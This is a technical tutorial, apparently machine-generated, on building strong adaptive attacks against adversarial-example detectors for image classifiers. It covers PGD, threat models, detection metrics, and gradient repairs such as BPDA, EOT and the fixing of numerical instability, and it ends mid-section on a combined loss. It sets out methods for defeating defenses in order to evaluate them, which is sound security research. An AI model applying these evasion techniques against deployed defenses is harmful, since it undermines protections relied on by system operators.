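# Building Stronger Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial-Example Detectors from Projected Gradient Descent

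## What a detector adds, and what counts as defeating it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see but still switch the classifier's answer from "truck" to "airplane". Some defenses try to make the classifier answer correctly anyway. Others leave the classifier mostly unchanged and add a detector, a component that scores how suspicious an input looks and rejects it when the score passes a threshold. Such a system can tolerate a classifier that fails on altered images, as long as the detector rejects them.

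Detectors have a poor record, although many researchers thought detection would be the easier task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detection schemes they tested, drawn from seven papers, though some required larger changes to the image. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen newer defenses, several of them detectors. Most of the thirteen had originally been tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense, but those attacks were too weak. Testing whether a detector works therefore requires a strong attack, and the usual starting point, projected gradient descent (PGD), does not account for a detector.

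### The classifier and the baseline attack

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z(x)_1, \dots, z(x)_K$, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{z(x)_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives that label for the image $x$. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, while an attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

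The limit on that change is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Most work on images measures the change with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may become anything from 92 to 108, and every pixel may change at once. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers are not bound by such neat limits. They still defend the norms because a norm makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a system that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

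An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class $t$, which is harder. Attack papers tend to report targeted results, since an attacker who can reach a chosen class can also reach some wrong class. Defense papers tend to report untargeted results, since a defense that stops untargeted attacks also stops targeted ones. Success rates from the two kinds of paper are therefore not directly comparable.

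PGD owes its standing in this field to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the untargeted attack starts from a random point $x_0$ within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and repeats the update

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $y$ is the true label. The targeted version puts $t$ in place of $y$ and a minus sign in place of the plus, so that the loss for the chosen class goes down.

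The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and each run finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height, so on the networks they studied, a single run came close to the best result from many runs. They examined only the classifier's loss, so this may not hold for a system with a detector.

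The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel changes. PGD keeps only the sign. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit this is the right thing to do: the norm charges for the largest single change only, so once one pixel has moved by some amount, every other pixel can move just as far for free. The direction of steepest ascent is the one in which each pixel takes a full step whichever way raises the loss. (Under an $\ell_2$ limit the steepest direction is the gradient itself, rescaled to unit length.)

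The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves in each step. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 for a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. The steps add up to more than the budget in both cases (0.4 against 0.3, and 14 against 8), so a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of its permitted range before the last step.

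The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the image back inside the budget after each step. For $\ell_\infty$, it clips each pixel to the interval $[x - \varepsilon, x + \varepsilon]$. Implementations also clip to the valid range of pixel values.

Repeating the step makes PGD a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which works the same way but takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it resistant. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

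### Two conditions instead of one

Now add a detector $g$, which gives each input a score, and a threshold $\phi$. The system rejects $x$ when $g(x) > \phi$. A targeted attack on the defended system succeeds only if one and the same image $x'$ satisfies

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') = t, \qquad g(x') \le \phi.$$

For an untargeted attack, the middle condition becomes $f(x') \ne y$. The attack is difficult because the same image must both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The clean image usually passes the detector, but the classifier labels it correctly. Baseline PGD uses only the classifier's loss, so it produces an image that the classifier gets wrong but the detector may well reject. If the detector does reject it, neither image is a successful attack, and finding both does not show that a third image would meet both conditions.

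*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is harder than ordinary misclassification, starting with how the first attacks posed the problem. Those attacks looked for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The size of the change is simple to minimize, but the constraint is hard to handle because the set of images that a neural network gets wrong has no simple shape, and nobody has a formula for the nearest point in it. PGD instead optimizes the classifier's error and constrains the size of the change. That works well because the images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. In the $\ell_\infty$ case the set is a box, and clipping finds the nearest point in it in a single operation.

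PGD makes misclassification the objective and enforces the limit on perturbation size by clipping. This no longer suffices with a detector, because misclassification and passing the detector are both nonlinear conditions on the outputs of complicated functions. One can be the objective, but the other remains a constraint, and no clipping rule can move a rejected image back into the set that the detector accepts. Attacks usually minimize a weighted sum of a classifier loss and a detector loss instead, which brings back the tuning problems that PGD had removed.

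A more specific reason detectors so often catch baseline PGD is that its objective has no stopping point. Once the classifier has given the wrong answer, the remaining steps keep raising the loss, until the classifier is far more confident in that wrong answer than it is in its answers on ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues found this in a detector that compares an input's logits with and without added noise, where PGD left an abnormally wide gap between the predicted class and the rest. The same detector also caught attacks that seek the smallest possible change, because their images sit so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise changes the prediction. Both signs result from the particular algorithm used, and a different algorithm need not produce them.

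### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defense works needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may do, and knows. The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks defines the attacker's goal, and the budget defines what the attacker may do. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases of attacker knowledge.

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the bare classifier.
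- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier and the detector, including their weights, and tries to defeat both at once. This is white-box access.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Their test of a detector by Grosse and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. The scheme gives the classifier one extra class for adversarial examples, which on MNIST is an eleventh class beside the ten digits. The defender trains an ordinary network, generates an adversarial example from every training image, labels these with the extra class, and trains a new network on both the clean and adversarial images.

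For the zero-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples against the ordinary network and passed them to the retrained one. The retrained network put 98.5% of them in the eleventh class and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly on the retrained network, aiming at one of the ten digits, and it succeeded every time. The mean $\ell_2$ distance between the original image and the adversarial one was 2.26, about 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended network.

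The aware attack needed no new method here because the detector is part of the classifier. An image that the network labels as a "3" can't also be in the eleventh class, so one loss is enough to both get the wrong label and avoid detection. Most detectors are separate from the classifier, which makes them harder to attack.

For the limited-knowledge case, Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half, trained a defended network on each half, built adversarial examples with full access to one network and tried them on the other. They also ran the same procedure on undefended networks. The attack worked 98% of the time in both cases, at a mean distance of 5.3 with the defense and 5.1 without it. Keeping the weights secret makes an attacker use larger changes whether or not the detector is present, and the detector itself adds about 4% to the mean distance.

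These figures come from Carlini and Wagner's own targeted $\ell_2$ attack, not PGD. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the nearest image that works. A success rate of 100% therefore means that it found some adversarial example for every digit, and any protection would have to appear as extra distance. The mean distance also doesn't show what share of the images would fit within a particular budget. Even so, an increase of a tenth in that mean is very little protection from a detector with a 98.5% detection rate.

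The zero-knowledge test is still worth running because it takes little effort and exposes the weakest detectors. Carlini and Wagner retrained a detector by Metzen and colleagues that had caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against their stronger attack, still computed without regard to the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% while rejecting 28% of clean images. Passing the test does not support a claim of security, however. Carlini and colleagues call it a bare minimum and report that Carlini and Wagner regret not having said so, because later papers cited their work to justify testing only against zero-knowledge attackers. A limited-knowledge test adds information only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the white-box attack has succeeded, since in every other case its outcome can be inferred from those two results.

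The argument for white-box access as the standard comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in computer security that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A defense can therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not the detector's design.

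### Measuring the detector

A detector's measured performance depends on its threshold $\phi$. Adversarial images count as positives and clean images as negatives. *RAID* (2020), a paper on one such detector, gives the standard definitions: the true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering $\phi$ raises both rates.

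Some papers swap the positive and negative labels. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) sets its threshold at a true positive rate of 99%, but its positives are correctly classified clean images, so the system rejects at most 1% of those. This would usually be called a false positive rate of 1%. The procedure is otherwise a good model because it fixes the threshold using only clean images, before any attack is run, and measures robustness afterwards.

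A detection rate means very little without the false positive rate, because a detector that rejects every input detects 100% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested the extra-class detector and a close relative of it on CIFAR-10, where neither had been claimed to work, and found that detecting 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images. If a system with those rates received 10,000 images, 100 of them attacks, it would stop 70 attacks and reject 3,960 clean images.

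The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Below 50%, the detector usually gives the clean image the higher score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, preferred the AUC to plain accuracy because the right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

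Reporting AUC is reasonable for comparing scoring methods, but it doesn't show what an evaluator most needs to know, which is how many attacks a detector catches at a given false-positive rate. For example, a hypothetical detector A might score 90% of attacks above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image. Detector B might give every attack the same score, with 10% of clean images above it and 90% below. Both have an AUC of exactly 90%, but with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches none.

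A detector's AUC also depends on the attack used to measure it. Bryniarski and colleagues ran FGSM on the honeypot defense, which trains hidden patterns into the classifier to lure attacks toward recognizable changes. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 6%, while the detector reached an AUC of 0.994. Both results are for a one-step attack that did not try to evade the detector. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold depends only on the clean images, but the true positive rate, the ROC curve and the AUC must be measured again for each new attack.

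For these reasons, Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the full ROC curve.

### Measuring the attack

The matching figure for the attacker is SR@N, which Bryniarski and colleagues define as the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the image to the chosen class and the detector doesn't reject it. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the attacked images reach the target class and the detector flags none of those, in which case every failure is due to the classifier. It could also mean that all the images reach the target class and the detector flags 6%, so every failure is due to the detector. Mixtures of the two give the same figure, so an evaluator who wants to improve an attack should look at the two failure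 rates separately.

Many published defenses set N at 5%. Bryniarski and colleagues also use SR@50 as an extreme case. A system that rejects half of its legitimate inputs has no practical use, so an attack that succeeds even at that setting leaves the defender without a usable threshold.

Failed attacks are the easiest thing to miscount. An attack that returns the clean image unchanged passes a detector with a 5% false positive rate 95% of the time, and it has achieved nothing. Consider 100 targeted attacks that end as follows (the numbers are invented):

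| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs the target class | 30 | 40 |
| Classifier still outputs the correct class | 25 | 5 |

The detector accepts 55 of the 100 images, but only 30 of those are evasions. The system classified the other 25 correctly, so it was right to accept them. Reporting a 55% evasion rate would nearly double the true rate of 30%. The detection rate also depends on which images are counted. The detector rejects 45% of all attacked images, but 57% of those that fooled the classifier.

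The same problem can arise with published results. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. In its tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.49% to 47.17%. A detection rate computed over all the attacked images would therefore combine images that fool the classifier with nearly as many that don't. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) avoids this by keeping only the images whose predicted class changed, along with their clean versions, and reports an AUC above 0.997 on that selection. This selection is sound if the evaluator also states how many attacks were excluded. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the detector was tested on a strong attack or on the few successes of a weak one.

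Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a system handles properly under attack, needs an explicit rule for rejections. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a system as robust on an image if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. Rejecting a clean image is therefore an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

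The clause about clean images is easy to leave out, and omitting it can raise the score considerably. At a false positive rate of 5%, *A Few Large Shifts* reports a clean accuracy of 88.70% for the whole system and a robust accuracy of 99.27% under PGD, where the classifier alone scores 0%. By Tramèr's rule, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the 99.27% must include rejected attacks on images whose clean versions the system also gets wrong. Under this rule, the same results give a robust accuracy between about 88.0% and 88.7%, which is about eleven points lower but still very good against that attack.

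When a paper gives only separate rates, Tramèr offers a rough conversion in which the robust error is at most the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks the detector misses, and the classifier's error on clean images. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these are 20%, 19% and 5%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. The sum is pessimistic because it counts an image twice when two of these errors occur on it. The conversion can't be done from an AUC alone.

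Subtracting SR@N from 100% gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If targeted attacks succeed on 94% of a set of images, robust accuracy on that set is at most 6%. But if they succeed on only 10%, robust accuracy could still be below 90%, because another wrong class might have been easier to reach. Tramèr's rule also covers every altered version within the budget, whereas an attack tries only a few of them. Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

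## Getting usable gradients from the whole defense

The first repair to the baseline attack is to get a usable gradient. If PGD follows a wrong gradient, a better loss will not help, because the attack will fail to minimize that loss too.

Software computes the gradient by backpropagation. It runs the system forwards on an image, then works backwards from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the derivatives of all the steps. If one step's derivative is zero, or is corrupted by randomness or rounding, it can make the whole product useless. Adversarial examples may still exist close to the image, but gradient descent can't find them.

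Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone designed the defense. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because a step has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defense makes random choices.
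- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as a defense that feeds a network's output back into it many times.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks circumvented six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their published claims held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

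### The order of work

The first step is to reproduce the defense authors' own result, with their code and trained weights if possible. Otherwise, a later drop in accuracy could come from a faulty copy of the defense rather than a better attack. When Bryniarski and colleagues converted the honeypot detector to another programming library, they sent their adversarial images to its authors, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

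The next step is to include every component of the defense in the function under attack. If a defense applies a preprocessing step $h$ before the classifier $f$, the attack must work on $f(h(x))$, not $f(x)$. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense that compresses each image to its largest frequency components, reconstructs it and classifies the result. The original evaluation used adversarial examples built against the classifier alone, and the compression undid most of them. Tramèr and colleagues implemented the preprocessing in an automatic differentiation library, found that every step was already differentiable, and ran a standard attack on the combined function. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

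The same applies to a detector. The gradient of its score has to reach the pixels through whatever features it extracts from the image.

The evaluator then checks the combined function for operations that are non-differentiable, random or numerically unstable. Reading the code is enough to find most of them. Computing the gradient twice on the same image also helps, because a gradient of exactly zero, an infinite value or a difference between the two runs shows where to look. The evaluator may have to alter the defense to get a usable gradient, but should always count successes on the original defense.

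### Steps without a useful derivative

Suppose a defense rounds pixel values to multiples of 32, so that 100 and 101 both become 96. The derivative of this step is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Backpropagation therefore returns a zero gradient for every pixel, and PGD does not update the image.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attack runs the real step $h$ on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a similar, differentiable function $\tilde h$ on the backward pass:

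$$\nabla_x L(h(x), y) \approx J_{\tilde h}(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_u L(u, y)\Big|_{u = h(x)}$$

Here $J_{\tilde h}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\tilde h$, with one row for each output and one column for each input. The other factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, taken at the real output of $h$.

Many preprocessing steps are meant to return an image close to the original, $h(x) \approx x$, so the natural stand-in is the identity function, $\tilde h(x) = x$. Its derivative matrix is the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to computing the classifier's gradient at $h(x)$ and applying it unchanged to $x$. Athalye and colleagues used this substitution against rounding and JPEG compression.

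Other steps need their own stand-in. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, where entry $k$ out of $l$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry is a step function with no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues replaced it on the backward pass with a ramp:

$$\tilde h(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

For a value of 0.66, the six entries that are 1 now have a slope of 1, so the gradient reaches the pixel through them. On CIFAR-10, the original attack left an encoded network with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget and to 1% at half of it. The encoding's inventors also combined it with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial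 training without the encoding keeps 47%, so adding the encoding made the network weaker, probably because the network had trained against the weaker attack.

BPDA uses its differentiable stand-in only on the backward pass. If the stand-in replaces the real step on both passes, the attack searches for images that fool a different system. Athalye and colleagues found that attacking this way was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defense that moves each image toward a more probable one before classifying it. BPDA also usually takes more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are slightly wrong.

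Tramèr and colleagues treat BPDA as a last resort, partly because a step that looks hard to differentiate may only need rewriting, as in the frequency-compression defense. Sometimes a smooth function can replace the step. For example, one defense takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three sets of class probabilities and ran ordinary PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, compared with 13.5% at the larger budget of 0.1 in the original evaluation.

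BPDA can also fail without any obvious sign, because the stand-in produces a gradient whether or not it is useful. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a detector by Hu and colleagues, came with an adaptive attack that minimized four loss terms. Two of them measured the classifier's loss after a further gradient step on the image, and the attack used BPDA because these two were not differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues objected that BPDA is not a general method for minimizing non-differentiable functions and works only when the loss is almost differentiable. Even a sensible stand-in may only partly succeed. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, succeeded only 45% of the time.

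### Random steps

Some defenses resize the image by a random amount, drop random pixels or switch off random parts of the network, making new random choices for each input. The attacker can't know the next choices, and a gradient computed with one set of choices is correct only for those choices. Because PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit keeps only the gradient's sign, any pixel whose true gradient is smaller than the noise moves in an almost random direction.

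Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single draw with an average. Write $r$ for the defense's random choices and $f_r$ for the classifier that results from them. The attack optimizes the expected loss, and since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

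with $n$ fresh draws at every step. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of $n$, while the cost grows in proportion to $n$. The number of draws need not be large. Athalye and colleagues found ten enough for stochastic activation pruning, which randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defense resizes and pads each image at random, and its authors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced that defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

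The attack has to average gradients as it runs. Mixup inference blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's outputs over the blends. The original adaptive attack generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged the finished images, which left the strongest version of the defense with about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending into the attacked function and averaged gradients at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense. Averaging the results of several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one, since none of them had a reliable gradient to follow.

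EOT suits any defense with random choices, and BPDA suits steps without a usable derivative. ME-Net, a preprocessing defense rather than a detector, needs both. It discards a random share of the pixels in each image and fills in the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a table of numbers from some of its entries. Its original evaluation used BPDA, with the identity replacing all the preprocessing, and repeated the attack from several random starting points. Each restart still followed gradients from single random draws, without the averaging that EOT does.

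Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, which reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 35%. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, keeping BPDA for the reconstruction, and accuracy fell to 15%. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so here too, adding ME-Net seems to have made adversarial training less effective by weakening the attack used during training.

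They also investigated the remaining 15% accuracy. BPDA with the identity assumes that the preprocessing returns something close to the original image, but the reconstruction method they studied returned roughly the image with its pixels still missing. They tried a more faithful version that backpropagated through the random mask and used BPDA only for the reconstruction, but it did slightly worse. Finally, they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, and still could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier itself somewhat robust. Attacking it alone removed both sources of gradient trouble, so the small difference between 15% and 10% suggests that better gradients would have lowered the defense's accuracy only slightly.

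Averaging can help even if the defense is deterministic. The k-winners-take-all defense sets all but the $k$ largest values in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the gradient is accurate only over a minute distance. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope over a wider region by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the image. A hundred PGD steps with these estimates reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defense from 50% to 0.16%.

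### Numerically unstable steps

Rounding can make a function's computed derivative useless even when its true derivative is usable. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its derivative is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$. At $z = 20$ the true derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is small but still usable because $\ell_\infty$ PGD uses only the sign. But in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, $\sigma(20)$ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is exactly 0. Similarly, $\sigma(-110)$ rounds to 0, so its computed logarithm is minus infinity.

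An ensemble based on error-correcting codes, another defense without a detector, appears to have had this problem. Each class has a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and each network in the ensemble learns to predict one digit of it. The system chooses a class by comparing the predicted digits with the codewords. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second result can't be right, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

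Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that each network ended in a sigmoid, that the system took the logarithm of the result and passed it to a softmax, and that the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. They suspected that this chain was ruining the gradients. They removed the final sigmoid and the logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner:

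$$L_{\text{margin}}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z(x)_i - z(x)_y$$

The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive when the classifier is wrong and involves no exponentials or logarithms that could round to zero. Accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues made both changes together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Three additions to the search then brought accuracy below 5%. The new version used a multi-targeted attack, which aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn and keeps any success. It ran this attack from five different random starts and accepted a success at any of the 100 steps, whereas the first version had checked only the last image. This makes up to 4,500 steps per image. Most of the fall in accuracy had already come from repairing the gradient and the loss, which took much less compute,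 and the wider search would have been a poor substitute for that repair.

Softmax can cause the same trouble without a sigmoid before it. In another defense that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the largest logit was typically near 0 and all the others near −200. The softmax probability of every other class is then about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the predicted class, but that alone reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Such an improvement in the attack is a reason to suspect a numerical problem. Dropping softmax and working directly with the distances from which the defense computed its logits brought accuracy below 0.5%.

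### An error in the attack itself

The fault can also lie in the attack code. The evaluation in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" included PGD with two different losses. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues expected a difference of a few percentage points at most, so they read the code and found that the paper's custom implementation of $\ell_\infty$ PGD did not take the sign of the gradient.

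A little algebra shows why the gap pointed to a fault of this sort. Suppose that only two classes have a noticeable probability, the correct class $y$ and one wrong class $j$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x\big(z(x)_j - z(x)_y\big)$$

which is the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by $1 - p_y$. This factor is positive, so the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, and standard PGD takes the same step with either loss. With more classes in play, the steps differ somewhat, which accounts for the usual few points.

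Without the sign, the factor sets the step length. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.999%, cross-entropy steps are 100,000 times shorter than margin-loss steps. Tramèr and colleagues report that the size of the cross-entropy gradient is often $10^{-5}$ or less on confident predictions and can reach 1 near the boundary between classes, while the size of the margin-loss gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. With a gradient of $10^{-5}$ and a step size of 0.01, a hundred steps move a pixel by at most 0.00001, one ten-thousandth of the budget, so the attack fails because it has hardly changed the image.

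A large gap between the two losses can also occur when $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1. The computed cross-entropy gradient is then zero, and taking its sign doesn't help. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 helps to tell the two causes apart. Scaling the loss doesn't change the result of correct $\ell_\infty$ PGD, so a changed result suggests that the attack isn't taking the gradient's sign, whereas a gradient of exactly zero stays at zero.

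The omission also affected the defense. One of the detector's two tests estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change its predicted class, and that PGD also lacked the sign operator. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have been more effective with standard PGD. The detector's developers told them the omission was intentional. Still, the 8.5% figure was weak evidence of how the defense would perform against standard PGD. Other attack code has similar problems. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) reports two previously unknown failures that affect many popular attack implementations, and proposes six automatic checks for attacks that are failing to optimize.

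### A detector that counts: the SPAM features

Detectors often compute image statistics, many of which involve counting. A count changes in whole numbers, so it has no useful derivative. Liu and colleagues built such a detector from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. They reasoned that adversarial perturbations disturb the normal relationship between neighboring pixels.

Its SPAM features start from the differences between adjacent pixels, taken in eight directions. For a row of pixels with the values 100, 102, 105 and 105, the rightward differences are −2, −3 and 0. The detector then estimates how likely each difference is to follow each other difference:

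$$M_{x,y} = \Pr\big(A_{i,j+1} = x \mid A_{i,j} = y\big)$$

where $A$ is the table of differences and $x$ and $y$ run from −3 to 3, which gives 49 probabilities per direction. The features are the average of these tables over the four horizontal and vertical directions, followed by the average over the four diagonal ones, or 98 numbers in all.

The detector discretizes differences to whole numbers so that they fit in a table of fixed size. During an attack, pixel values are real numbers, and differences of 2.3 and 2.4 both count as 2. A small change to a pixel therefore usually changes no count, and backpropagation returns a zero gradient.

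Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the count with a sum that varies inside each bin. Let $A_1$ be the table of differences and $A_2$ the same table shifted by one pixel, so that matching entries form a consecutive pair. A mask $K$ equals 1 where $x \le A_2 < x+1$ and $y \le A_1 < y+1$, and 0 elsewhere. The approximate count of pairs in bin $(x, y)$ is

$$X_{x,y} = \frac{1}{x} \sum_{i,j} K_{i,j} \, (A_2)_{i,j}$$

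and dividing each column of $X$ by its sum gives the probabilities $M$. In the bin for $x = 2$, a difference of 2.3 now contributes $2.3/2 = 1.15$ instead of 1, and its contribution has a slope of $1/2$. The gradient can therefore pass through the count to the pixels.

The approximation is rough because it still jumps where a difference moves from one bin to the next, and the slope inside a bin doesn't indicate when that jump will come. As printed, the formula also divides by zero when $x = 0$, a very common difference in smooth parts of an image. Anyone reusing it needs another rule for that bin, such as adding the same constant to the differences and to $x$. The gradients were still good enough for the attack to evade detection on almost every image at a false positive rate of 5%.

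It is less clear which detector that attack defeated. Liu and colleagues fed the SPAM features to an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants, simple classifiers that each divide the data with a straight line. Bryniarski and colleagues considered the ensemble highly non-differentiable and not essential to the proposal, so they trained a small three-layer neural network on the features instead. They write that they used its gradients to attack the "original, non-differentiable detector", but do not make clear whether this included the original ensemble. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against SPAM features as a basis for detection than against the complete published system. Testing the finished adversarial images on the original ensemble would settle this without needing gradients.

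## Combining the classifier and the detector in one loss

Once gradients from both the classifier and the detector reach the pixels, PGD needs a loss that covers both, usually a weighted sum. For a targeted attack, Bryniarski and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; L(x', t) + \lambda \, g(x')$$

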